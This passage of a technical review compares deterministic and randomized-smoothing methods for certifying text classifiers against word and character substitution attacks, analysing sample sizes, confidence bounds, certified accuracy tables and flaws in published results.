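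Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one. This applies to IBP even if it rounds its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Those limits contain the exact result, but a program that adds the same numbers in another order or at lower precision can produce a result outside them. The researchers demonstrate this with networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers tested missed this change. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

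Building such a network requires control over its weights, but a word substitution attacker can change only the text. For an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters only when the verified lead is extremely small, so it is a much smaller practical problem than a 5% failure probability. Rounding can still make a deterministic certificate wrong for the program that actually runs.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding errors in image smoothing can make the computed certified radius slightly larger than the true one. Smoothing over words largely avoids this problem because it picks words instead of adding noise to numbers. The base classifier can be any program that labels text, so the certificate applies to the classifier with its rounding errors included. The deployed system must therefore use the same software and hardware as the certification run, or at least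 return the same labels.

### Reducing the number of samples

A fixed sample count uses more copies than easy texts need. By Hoeffding's inequality at α = 0.05, a sampled share 0.2 above the threshold needs 38 copies, while a share 0.02 above it needs 3,745. But checking the ordinary bound after every copy and stopping at the first success makes a false certificate more likely, because each check is another chance for error.

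One solution is to fix several checkpoints in advance and divide α among them. Horváth and colleagues (2022) did this for images, with checkpoints at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously at all sample counts, with a total failure probability of α.

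One of the two methods for constructing them uses betting. To rule out a vote share p, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. The gambler puts a fraction r of the money on the top label, where r = (top-label votes so far + 0.5) / (copies so far + 1), and the rest on the other labels. A vote for the top label multiplies the money by r/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p). If p is the true share, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the procedure can reject p once it does.

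For the 50-word text with one changed word, the procedure must reject every share up to 0.6. If all votes agree, the money bet against 0.6 is 18.4 after nine copies and 29.1 after ten. At α = 0.05, the procedure rejects 0.6 once this amount reaches 20, so ten copies are enough. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only six unanimous votes, but it could not draw more copies if one of the six disagreed.

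On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Voráček compared the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image was robust at a given radius.

| Radius | Checkpoints | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

The other method updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and needed 635, 2,557 and 2,670 copies. These savings apply to a yes-or-no question at a fixed radius, which for text means a fixed word budget. Finding the largest budget a text supports can take more copies, because the bound has to fall between two thresholds.

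The sample count can also depend on the input. Voráček describes an earlier method that roughly estimates the vote share, then uses a heuristic to choose a sample count that should keep the loss of certified radius below a set limit. A confidence sequence can guarantee that limit by stopping once the interval is narrow enough. On CIFAR-10, the power-of-two method needed about 49,000 copies for an interval 0.02 wide and 198,000 for one 0.01 wide. Here too, halving the width took about four times as many copies.

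Tightening the bound itself gives a smaller gain. The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because votes are whole numbers. Voráček removes this excess caution by using a random number w between 0 and 1 in the calculation. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), up to a maximum of 1. With 100 copies, α = 0.05 and w = 0.5, the bound is 0.977 instead of 0.970.

For short texts, classifying every possible copy can take less computation than sampling. A 19-word sentence, about the average length in SST-2, has 3,876 copies when 80% of its words are hidden and four stay visible, fewer than the 5,000 that Zeng and colleagues sample. A 40-word news item with 95% of its words hidden has only 780. Enumeration gives the exact vote shares, so the certificate has no failure probability and there is no need to abstain on near-ties. The deployed system can also enumerate the copies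 of the attacked text, which removes its sampling error. With 90% of its words hidden, however, the same news item has 91,390 copies, and sampling takes less computation.

If sampling is necessary, a modest number of copies may be enough. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive scaling laws for models that take both an image and a text. Their noise affects only the image, and they leave changes to words for future work. On average, n copies give a certified radius of approximately

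1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius with unlimited copies, where z depends on α and is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The average loss of certified accuracy is at most about z/√n. The formula for the radius assumes that most inputs have a vote share above 0.7.

In the experiments with harmful prompts, the radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and half the radius with 10,000. Certified accuracy was only about 15% lower with 100 copies than with 10,000, well within the predicted limit.

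The radius formula for images doesn't apply to word budgets. The radius keeps growing as the proven vote share approaches 100%, so extra copies keep increasing it, but a word budget rises in whole steps and has a maximum. If 95% of the copies of the 50-word text receive the correct label, a sample of 100 proves a vote share of at least 89.8%, which certifies four changed words when β = 1. A sample of 1,000 proves about 93.7% and certifies five. No larger sample can certify six, because that requires a true vote share above 98.7%.

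## Certified accuracy when every word may be swapped for a listed synonym

Randomized and deterministic methods can both certify predictions against an attacker who may replace every word with a listed synonym, so most direct comparisons between them use this attacker. Ye and colleagues ran the first such comparison, on IMDB and Amazon product reviews. They trained the IBP networks of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues on the schedules recommended in those papers, and gave all the methods the same synonym table. On IMDB, the two IBP-trained CNNs reached certified accuracies of 79.74% and 78.74%. SAFER reached 81.16% with a CNN, 82.03% with a character-level CNN, and 87.35% with BERT.

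SAFER with BERT has a certified accuracy 7.6 points higher than the better IBP network. Switching from IBP to smoothing while keeping a CNN accounts for 1.4 of these points, and replacing the CNN with BERT adds the other 6.2.

### Is the 1.4-point lead real?

Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 randomly chosen IMDB reviews, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is roughly how much it would typically change with another random sample. If each method were tested on its own sample, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the lead.

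The two methods probably labelled the same reviews, which makes the comparison more precise. Even so, a lead of about 18 reviews is statistically significant only if they disagreed on at most 82 of the 1,250. Each method fails on roughly a fifth of the reviews, so they would have to share more than four fifths of their failures. Ye and colleagues don't report how many they shared.

The sample size is a little uncertain, because none of the five IMDB scores corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 1,250. For example, 1,014 certified reviews would give 81.12% and 1,015 would give 81.20%, so no count gives the reported 81.16%. The scores may be averages over several runs, or they may come from all 25,000 test reviews, in which case a lead of 1.4 points would be four standard errors.

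False certificates matter less, because they inflate the score by at most 0.2 percentage points on average. At α = 0.01, SAFER may wrongly certify up to 1% of the non-robust reviews on average, and with a score of 81%, non-robust reviews make up about a fifth of the sample.

SAFER's lead over IBP also depends on K, the limit on the size of SAFER's perturbation sets. SAFER leads by 1.4 points with K = 100 and 0.2 points with K = 250, but IBP leads by 2.4 points with K = 50. With CNNs, the two methods therefore do about equally well on this test. The 6.2-point gain from BERT is more reliable, since it is over four standard errors even assuming separate samples.

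### Amazon reviews

On Amazon, SAFER's certified accuracy is 24.92%, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the two IBP networks. Its lead of 10.9 points over the better IBP network is too large to be due to chance, because the sample of 6,500 reviews gives standard errors of about half a point and false certificates can add at most 0.8 points on average.

However, all three scores are very low. The reviews have five possible labels, so a classifier that gave every review the most common label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%. Both IBP networks score below 20%, and SAFER exceeds it by less than five points.

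If a network trained with IBP is less accurate than a classifier that always gives the same answer, its training has probably gone wrong. Xie and Alanwar found that an unsuitable schedule lowered accuracy by twenty points on IMDB, which suggests one possible reason. SAFER did better in the Amazon test under these settings, but the result is little guide to what a well-trained IBP network could achieve on the same data.

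### Why IBP has three different scores on IMDB

Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% for their CNN, 5.5 points less than in the test by Ye and colleagues. They used 1,000 test reviews, so the difference is about three standard errors and is unlikely to come from the choice of reviews.

Their language-model filter can't explain the difference either, because removing substitutes makes certificates easier to obtain, and Ye and colleagues mention no such filter.

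The most likely cause is the synonym table. Unlike Jia and colleagues, Ye and colleagues don't limit the number of substitutes per word. But before comparing word vectors, they remove components that most of the vectors share, a step called "all-but-the-top". This tends to make words less similar, so fewer pairs may pass the similarity threshold.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* helps separate the two effects because it tests an IBP CNN on IMDB with Jia and colleagues' table but without the filter.

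| Synonym table | Language-model filter | Certified accuracy of the IBP CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | yes | 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | no | 68.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | no | 79.7% |

Removing the filter lowers certified accuracy by about 5.6 points, and switching to the other table raises it by about 11.1. These estimates are rough because each group trained its own network. Jia and colleagues also delete words outside the vocabulary, and Ye and colleagues don't say whether they do the same. Keeping such words would raise certified accuracy.

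### A harder table for SAFER

SAFER loses most of its advantage with the unfiltered table of Jia and colleagues. In the same test, SAFER with BERT reached 69.20% certified accuracy on IMDB, 18 points less than with its own table and 0.6 points more than the IBP CNN. Even if both scores came from all 25,000 test reviews, that lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. On Yelp reviews, the IBP CNN reached 83.81% and SAFER with BERT 80.63%.

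The table hurts SAFER more than IBP, probably because it contains a chain of 19,122 near-synonyms. IBP's boxes contain only a word's own substitutes, so the chain's length doesn't affect them. SAFER takes its perturbation sets from the whole chain, so either the sets overlap imperfectly or the random copies lose much of their meaning. The paper on the CISS method reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as the noise increased.

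SAFER's scores in this test call for some caution because its accuracy under attack matches its certified accuracy to two decimal places on both test sets. If both figures are correct, the attack flipped every correctly classified text that lacked a certificate, which is unlikely because the certificate assumes the worst possible base classifier. The paper may have used one number for both. The IBP network scored 74.80% under attack on IMDB, so its robust accuracy is between 68.6% and 74.8% and may be well above SAFER's certified 69.2%.

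### CISS: interval bounds followed by noise

CISS combines the two routes. A small CNN, the encoder, turns the text into a vector s, and IBP computes a box that contains the vectors of all permitted variants. The system then adds random Gaussian noise to s many times, and BERT, behind a small decoder, classifies the noisy copies. If ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the box in coordinate i, an attack can move the vector by at most

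D = √( Σ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² ).

As with smoothing for images, a proven vote share of p protects the label within a radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. CISS issues a certificate if D is at most R. For example, if an attack can move a two-coordinate vector by up to 1.2 and 0.9, D is 1.5. With σ = 1, the text then needs a vote share of at least 93.3%.

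IBP propagates intervals only through the shallow encoder, so they stay narrow enough to use. Certification of the deep network after the encoder relies on the noise.

Training has to make D small and R large, so CISS penalizes the network whenever D exceeds R minus a safety margin. Lowering the weight of this penalty from 4 to 0.25 reduced certified accuracy on IMDB from 75.3% to 48.1%. The noise level σ has little effect on certified accuracy, because the encoder can learn to scale its vectors to suit the noise. On Yelp, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4.

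In the main test, CISS reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB, 10.0 and 7.3 points higher than SAFER. Both methods used BERT and the same synonym table. The choice of smoothing method made more difference here than the choice between IBP and SAFER did on IMDB. CISS scored 78.29% under attack on IMDB, so its robust accuracy there is between 76.45% and 78.29%.

These certificates used 30,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. With 300 copies and α = 0.05, certified accuracy fell only to 90.47% and 75.25%. The certified radius for a unanimous vote is about 3.5 with the first setting and 2.3 with the second, so an attack evidently cannot move the vectors of most certified texts by more than about 2.3.

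### Text-CRS: a limit on the total rank of the substitutes

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compares its smoothing method with SAFER and CISS, but not with any purely deterministic verifier. Like SAFER, the Text-CRS method replaces words with random synonyms, but it chooses close synonyms more often than distant ones. It ranks a word's synonyms by similarity, and the probability of choosing the synonym with rank k falls roughly as exp(−εk).

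The certificate limits the sum of the ranks of the attacker's substitutes. Replacing ten words with their nearest synonyms costs 10, and so does replacing one word with its tenth-nearest synonym. If the top label's vote share is at least p₁ and every other label's is at most p₂, the certified sum is the larger of

ln(p₁/p₂) / 2ε and −ln(1 − p₁ + p₂) / ε.

For a 50-word sentence, a sum of 200 allows the attacker to replace every word with any of its four nearest synonyms. The limit is more restrictive for longer texts. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 5 divided by the size of the synonym list (50, 100 or 250). Even a unanimous vote of the 100,000 copies they draw certifies a sum of at most 89, 178 or 444 respectively, while their IMDB reviews average 215 words. With the 50-synonym list, no certificate can cover replacing 100 words of a review with their nearest synonyms.

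The paper's main table of certified accuracies omits the sum that the scores cover. The published procedure accepts any text whose top label provably has more than half the votes. With two labels, a vote share of 51% and a list of 50 synonyms, the certified sum is 0.2, too small to cover even one replacement. The scores probably measure how often the smoothed classifier is right with a provable majority, which is much closer to clean accuracy than to certified accuracy.

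The accuracies Zhang and colleagues report support this reading. For BERT on IMDB with the shortest synonym list, certified accuracy is 89.6% and clean accuracy is 91.5%. For an LSTM, certified accuracy is 84.0%, higher than the clean accuracy of 83.4%, which is impossible if both describe the same classifier on the same reviews.

The proof also has a gap. The smoothed classifier receives only the substitute, so it draws random copies from the substitute's own list. The proof instead treats these copies as if they came from the original word's ranked list, shifted by the substitute's rank. Suppose "excellent" has "superb" on its list and "good" does not. Replacing "good" with "excellent" then produces copies the original text could never produce, and the proof doesn't account for the votes on these copies. SAFER handles this case through the overlap between perturbation sets.

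The differences between the methods are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues certified only 500 texts per test set. With BERT and the shortest synonym list, their method leads SAFER by 3.2 points on IMDB, about 1.6 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, and by 0.8 points, or four texts, on AG News. Their table shows two exceptions to their claim that their method is more accurate than both competitors in every setting. SAFER scored 82.8% and their method 82.6% on Amazon with an LSTM and the shortest list. CISS scored 84.0% and their method 78.8% on IMDB with BERT and the longest list.

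### Which scores are comparable

The scores in the table below are percentages and are comparable only within a column, between rows with the same letter. The group C rows use the shortest synonym list and may not cover any substitutions, so their scores can't be compared with those in groups A and B.

| Group | Method | Base model | Synonym table | n | α | IMDB | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
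| A | IBP (Jia and colleagues) | CNN | Ye and colleagues | – | – | 79.74 | 14.00 (Amazon) |
| A | IBP (Huang and colleagues) | CNN | Ye and colleagues | – | – | 78.74 | 12.36 (Amazon) |
| A | SAFER | CNN | Ye and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.01 | 81.16 | 24.92 (Amazon) |
| A | SAFER | character CNN | Ye and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.01 | 82.03 | – |
| A | SAFER | BERT | Ye and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.01 | 87.35 | – |
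| B | IBP (Jia and colleagues) | CNN | Jia and colleagues, unfiltered | – | – | 68.60 | 83.81 (Yelp) |
| B | SAFER | BERT | Jia and colleagues, unfiltered | not stated | 0.001 | 69.20 | 80.63 (Yelp) |
| B | CISS | BERT | Jia and colleagues, unfiltered | 30,000 | 0.001 | 76.45 | 90.58 (Yelp) |
| C | SAFER | BERT | similar to Ye and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.001 | 86.4 | 92.0 (AG News) |
| C | CISS | BERT | similar to Ye and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.001 | 84.8 | 85.6 (AG News) |
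| C | Text-CRS | BERT | similar to Ye and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.001 | 89.6 | 92.8 (AG News) |

No group has scores for both routes on the same transformer. The only published attempt to get both appears to be in the CISS paper, where IBP gave no usable bounds for BERT. Wherever SAFER uses BERT in groups A and B, the IBP result it is compared with uses a CNN. This comparison is fair for someone choosing a system, since being able to use BERT is one of smoothing's main advantages, but it doesn't show which route gives the tighter certificate for a given network.

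The one-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 77.4% on SST-2. A test of SAFER could use a network of the same design with the same synonym lists.

### Entailment

The two IBP networks of Jia and colleagues had certified accuracies of 72.7% and 72.4% on all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. There appears to be no published certified accuracy for a smoothed classifier on this task.

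Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on SNLI but report only its accuracy under attack. The attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained for longer and with an improved procedure. RanMASK runs the base classifier on many masked copies of the input, then returns either the label with the most votes or the label with the highest total score.

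| Classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 3.9% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| RanMASK, summed scores | 10.8% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| RanMASK, majority vote | 21.5% | 5.8% | 23.0% |

These figures can't be compared directly with IBP's 72.7%, because they are upper bounds on robust accuracy and the attackers have more freedom. TextFooler, for example, chooses from 50 neighbours per word, while Jia and colleagues allow at most eight. But apart from sampling error, the figures limit what any certificate could achieve. If an attacker may use all of TextFooler's substitutes, no sound procedure could certify more than about 22% of the pairs for this smoothed classifier.

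The masking rate also rules out certificates against arbitrary replacements. RanMASK hid only 15% of the words in this test, so if one word is replaced, the right label is guaranteed to keep only about 15% of the votes even if the original vote was unanimous, far short of a majority.

Attacks may also make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is. On AG News, Zeng and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% with majority voting but 26.1% with summed scores. TextFooler looks for word replacements that lower the correct label's score. SAFER's votes are nearly unanimous, so small changes in the base classifier's scores don't change the votes, and the search gets stuck. An attack that didn't depend on these small changes might change many more predictions.

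SAFER could be better suited than RanMASK to certification on SNLI, because a short hypothesis has few replaceable words. If it has five such words, each with an overlap of 0.95, any vote share above 72.6% is enough for a certificate, before allowing for sampling error. The long chains in Jia and colleagues' table could make the overlaps much smaller, as they probably did on IMDB and Yelp.

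## Certified accuracy when a few words may be replaced by anything

An attacker with a word budget may replace only a few words, but may replace them with anything. Interval methods fail against this attacker because the box for each position must contain the vectors of the whole vocabulary. As *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* points out, the attacker may pick any position, so every position gets the same box, and together the boxes contain every text of that length. All 40-word texts, for example, then have identical bounds, so IBP could certify one of them only if the network gave every 40-word text the same label.

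The boxes also don't account for the word budget, although this is easy to fix in a very simple model. Suppose a classifier averages one score per word, all scores in the vocabulary lie between −1 and 1, and a 40-word review averages 0.4. One replacement lowers the average by at most 0.05, so the review keeps its label after any seven replacements. Deeper networks are harder because the verifier has to track the budget through every layer. The simplex from the section on interval bounds accounts for the budget only in the first layer. It also needs one evaluation per possible replacement, which is about two million for a 40-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000.

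Masking avoids the problem, because Δ depends only on how many words changed and not on what they became.

### RanMASK on news and sentiment

Zeng and colleagues certified RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST-2. The table shows clean accuracy in percent and the median certified budget in words. The median before the slash is as published, and the one after it corrects the counting error described earlier. The ceiling is the largest budget that a unanimous vote could certify, calculated for a 40-word text on AG News and a 20-word text on SST-2.

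| Words hidden | AG News: accuracy | Median | Ceiling | SST-2: accuracy | Median | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | – | 92.4 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 91.2 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 89.3 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 84.3 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 83.3 | 2 / 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9 | 3 / 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 / 2 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 / 1 | 2 |
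| 90% | 91.1 | 5 / 4 | 6 | 49.6 | none | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 / 4 | 11 | – | – | – |

On AG News, the corrected median equals the ceiling until 75% of the words are hidden, so up to that point only the masking rate limits the budget. Above 75%, the classifier's votes limit it. Increasing the masking rate from 90% to 95% raises the ceiling from six words to eleven, but the median stays at four and clean accuracy drops by 5.3 points.

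The corrected medians still depend on the shortcut β = p. With 90% of a 40-word text hidden, a median of four words implies a typical vote share between about 78% and 87%. With β = 1, certifying three words requires a vote share of 77.7% and certifying four requires 85.5%, so the sound median is probably three. On SST-2 with 80% hidden, the same calculation gives a median of one word or zero.

For their attack tests on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues hid only 30% of the words, because clean accuracy was higher at that rate. At that rate, no prediction can be certified against even one replaced word. The attacks, which had no fixed limit on the number of words they could replace, also did more damage on SST-2 than on AG News, where 90% of the words were hidden. TextFooler cut accuracy on SST-2 to 5.4% for plain RoBERTa and 12.9% for RanMASK. On AG News, it cut accuracy to 15.8% for plain RoBERTa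 and 55.1% for RanMASK.

Zeng and colleagues could not train a usable classifier on SST-2 with 90% of the words hidden, because only about 10% of the copies of a sentence then show the word that decides its sentiment. A news item usually has many words that indicate its topic. If ten of its 40 words do, and each copy shows four words, about 70% of the copies show at least one of those ten.

A single decisive word also explains why SST-2 accuracy can be fairly high while the budgets stay near zero. With 80% of the words hidden, a fifth of the copies show the decisive word. If the classifier gets those copies right and splits evenly on the rest, the correct label receives 60% of the votes. That is enough to classify the sentence correctly, but a sound certificate against one replacement needs more than 70%.

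### Deleting words instead of hiding them

CERT-ED, the method of Huang and colleagues, deletes each word independently with a fixed probability r and closes the gaps. Two texts that differ in d words can produce the same copy whenever the procedure deletes all d of them, which happens with probability rᵈ. The certificate therefore requires

p(top) − p(second) > 2(1 − rᵈ).

This is the general smoothing condition with q = 1 − rᵈ, and it does not use a shortcut such as setting β = p. The same budget also covers inserted and deleted words.

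Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with their own rerun of RanMASK, using RoBERTa and the full test sets for both. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used SpamAssassin (emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). The table shows clean accuracy with 90% of the words hidden or deleted, and median budgets at 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Test set | Average words | RanMASK: accuracy | RanMASK: medians | CERT-ED: accuracy | CERT-ED: medians |
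|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.43 | 2, 4, 4 | 91.72 | 2, 3, 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.87 | 1, 2, 2 | 88.26 | 1, 2, 3 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 97.65 | 3, 6, 11 | 97.81 | 3, 6, 10 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.91 | 3, 6, 10 | 98.28 | 3, 6, 10 |
| SatNews | 385 | 92.09 | 4 at 90%, 2 at 80%, 7 at 95% | 93.18 | 5 at 90%, 2 at 80%, 8 at 95% |

RanMASK's last median on IMDB is meaningless because its clean accuracy there was exactly 50%, which suggests that it gave every review the same label. A classifier that does this is wrong on half the reviews and perfectly robust on the other half, so the median falls on the boundary between these two groups.

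Huang and colleagues conclude that CERT-ED does better than RanMASK on all five test sets except AG News. They base this on clean accuracy and on the number of altered texts that a certificate covers. That number includes texts with inserted and deleted words, which RanMASK doesn't certify. For replacements alone, nine of the 15 pairs of medians are equal, and each method leads in three, counting the failed IMDB run. CERT-ED's remaining advantage is 0.2 to 1.4 points of clean accuracy on the four sets with longer texts.

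The comparison may still be unfair to CERT-ED. The rerun's medians on AG News match the corrected ones above, so it probably also uses the shortcut β = p. With 90% of a 40-word text hidden, the shortcut certifies four replacements from a vote of 77.6%. CERT-ED needs 84.4% for the same four if all the other votes go to one label. An 80% vote would then certify four replacements for RanMASK and three for CERT-ED, which are their medians on AG News.

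Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for RanMASK's lead on short texts. Mask markers preserve the text's length and the positions of the visible words, which deletion loses. In long texts, however, hundreds of markers may confuse the classifier. Both explanations could be true, and a rerun with β = 1 would show how much each contributes.

### Text length and task

AG News items are both longer than SST-2 sentences and easier to classify from a few words, so comparing those two test sets can't separate the effect of length from that of the task. IMDB's film reviews and SpamAssassin's emails make a better comparison because they have almost the same average length. With 90% of the words deleted, CERT-ED's median budget is two words on IMDB and six on SpamAssassin, and six is the most that any vote could certify at this rate. With 99% deleted, the medians are six and 25 words,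 with clean accuracies of 68.0% and 84.2%. The task evidently matters a great deal, since even AG News has a higher median than IMDB at 90% deletion, with texts a sixth as long.

Length also matters within a single test set. Huang and colleagues divide each set into four groups by length and report how many altered texts the median certificate covers, from which word budgets can be calculated. On AG News, CERT-ED's median budget at 90% deletion rises from two words in the shortest group, which averages 27 words, to four in the longest, which averages 51. On IMDB, it rises only from two words to three, although the average length increases from 92 words to 461. Longer news items apparently contain more clues to their topic, while longer reviews may add plot summary or mixed opinions.

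### From a median budget to certified accuracy

Two classifiers with the same median budget can have different certified accuracies at a fixed budget. Suppose one certifies 88% of texts against two replacements and 5% against three, while the other certifies 51% and 49%. Both have a median of two, but their certified accuracies differ by 37 points at two replacements and 44 points at three.

Clean accuracy also affects the median, because misclassified texts count as failures. CERT-ED labels 58.6% of five-label Yelp reviews correctly, so it would need to certify about 85% of those correctly labeled reviews to reach a median of one. It certifies fewer than that, so its median is zero.

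Zeng and colleagues don't report certified accuracy at a fixed budget, and the papers on CERT-ED and its successor show it only as curves. If misclassified texts count as zero, the mean budget is more informative than the median, because it equals the sum of the certified accuracies at all budgets from one word upwards. For example, a text with a budget of three counts as certified at one, two and three words, so it contributes to the certified accuracy at each.

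*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports mean budgets. The table shows clean accuracy in percent before the slash and the mean budget in words after it. RanMASK hides 90% of the words, and CERT-ED deletes the same share.

| Test set | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 57.2 / 0.61 | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 86.9 / 2.33 | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
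| SpamAssassin | 97.7 / 5.09 | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| LUN | 97.9 / 4.83 | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

The published version of this table labels the IMDB rows SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin rows Yelp, but accuracies elsewhere in the paper show the correct labels. The RanMASK results match those of the CERT-ED rerun, so the same doubt about β applies.

At a rate of 90%, neither RanMASK nor CERT-ED can certify more than six replacements, so dividing the mean by six gives the average certified accuracy over budgets of one to six words. For CERT-ED, this average is 12.5% on Yelp, 39% on IMDB, 84% on SpamAssassin and 82% on LUN. RanMASK's averages are within about two points of these.

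### Deleting more from longer texts

AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. Its rate for a text of h words is

max(r₀, 1 − k/h),

where r₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. On IMDB, with r₀ = 90% and k = 23, a 100-word review loses 90% of its words and a 460-word review loses 95%. AdaptDel+ instead divides the texts into groups by length and searches for the best k for each group on training data.

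The proof is complicated because inserting or deleting a word changes the length and therefore the rate. Replacing a word changes neither, so CERT-ED's condition applies unchanged to the word-budget attacker, with the text's own rate as r. By the same reasoning, RanMASK could hide a larger share of longer texts without new theory. AdaptDel's published budgets cover insertions, deletions and replacements, so its budgets for replacements alone are at least as large.

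AdaptDel's mean budgets are 14% to 32% higher than CERT-ED's, and its clean accuracy is at most 1.6 points lower. Part of the gain in budget comes from deleting more, since AdaptDel always deletes at least the fixed 90% and often more.

The same applies to AdaptDel+, which more than doubles CERT-ED's mean on SpamAssassin and LUN. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ reaches a mean of 12.35 at 96.9% clean accuracy, and ordinary AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% comes close, with a mean of 11.58 at 97.7%. Most of the improvement there evidently comes from the higher rate, and the search for the best k adds little.

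### Large language models

Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT with ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They used 2,000 texts per test set and 1,000 altered copies of each text. They compared CluCERT with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, in which the language model itself fills in the hidden words. The table shows mean budgets in words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
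| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

CluCERT's budgets are estimates, not certificates, because its proof has the gaps described earlier. They also count replacements in a shortened text rather than in the original, because a language model first reduces each text to its most important words. One replacement in the original can change which words the model keeps. If it makes the model keep three different words, the shortened texts differ in at least three places, and a budget of two doesn't cover the attack.

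The baselines use the same shortening step, so their budgets have this problem too. None of the figures can be compared with the results for RoBERTa. SelfDenoise fills the gaps using only the visible words, so its copies of the original and the altered text follow the same distribution when every changed word is hidden. Its gain over RanMASK, about 11% on both test sets, is therefore easier to reconcile with a valid proof than CluCERT's larger gain.

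Wang and colleagues also report a mean budget of 1.16 words on GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems. A certificate makes even less sense there than for short sentiment texts, because replacing "five" with "six" changes the correct answer.

### A deterministic certificate for character edits

The closest deterministic method counts character edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* presents LipsLev, which calculates a limit G on how much a single edit can change one label's lead over another. If the lead is s, the label is safe against fewer than s/G edits. With G = 1, a lead of 2.7 certifies the label against up to two edits.

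The classifier is a convolutional network that adds up the outputs of its last convolutional layer over all positions. To find G, the method multiplies three quantities:

- the distance between the final weights of the two labels;
- a limit on how much each convolutional layer can amplify a change, multiplied over the layers;
- the largest length of any character's vector or, if greater, the largest distance between two of them.

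Training keeps G at 1, so the network has to learn large leads without becoming more sensitive to edits. On AG News, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two.

These certificates cover few word replacements, but a certificate for one replaced word covers any number of character edits within that word, as long as they don't add a space. For example, it covers changing "good" to "bad", which takes three character edits, or to "terrible", which takes eight.

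CERT-ED can be compared directly with LipsLev on AG News because any single character edit amounts to at most two word edits. At worst, it splits a word or joins two, which is equivalent to one word replacement plus one insertion or deletion. With 80% of the words deleted, CERT-ED's median certificate covers two word edits, so it certifies at least half of the news items against any single character edit, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev.

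This comparison favours the smoothed system but doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method, because CERT-ED uses a pretrained RoBERTa while LipsLev uses a much simpler convolutional network. Unlike LipsLev's certificates, CERT-ED's also have a 5% failure probability.

In principle, LipsLev could also handle the word-budget attacker, because its theorem works for any set of symbols, including whole words. The limit would then depend on the largest distance between any two word vectors in the vocabulary. Unlike a box, it would grow with the number of replaced words rather than the length of the text. No test of this version appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether such a network could still classify accurately.

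## Computing cost per input

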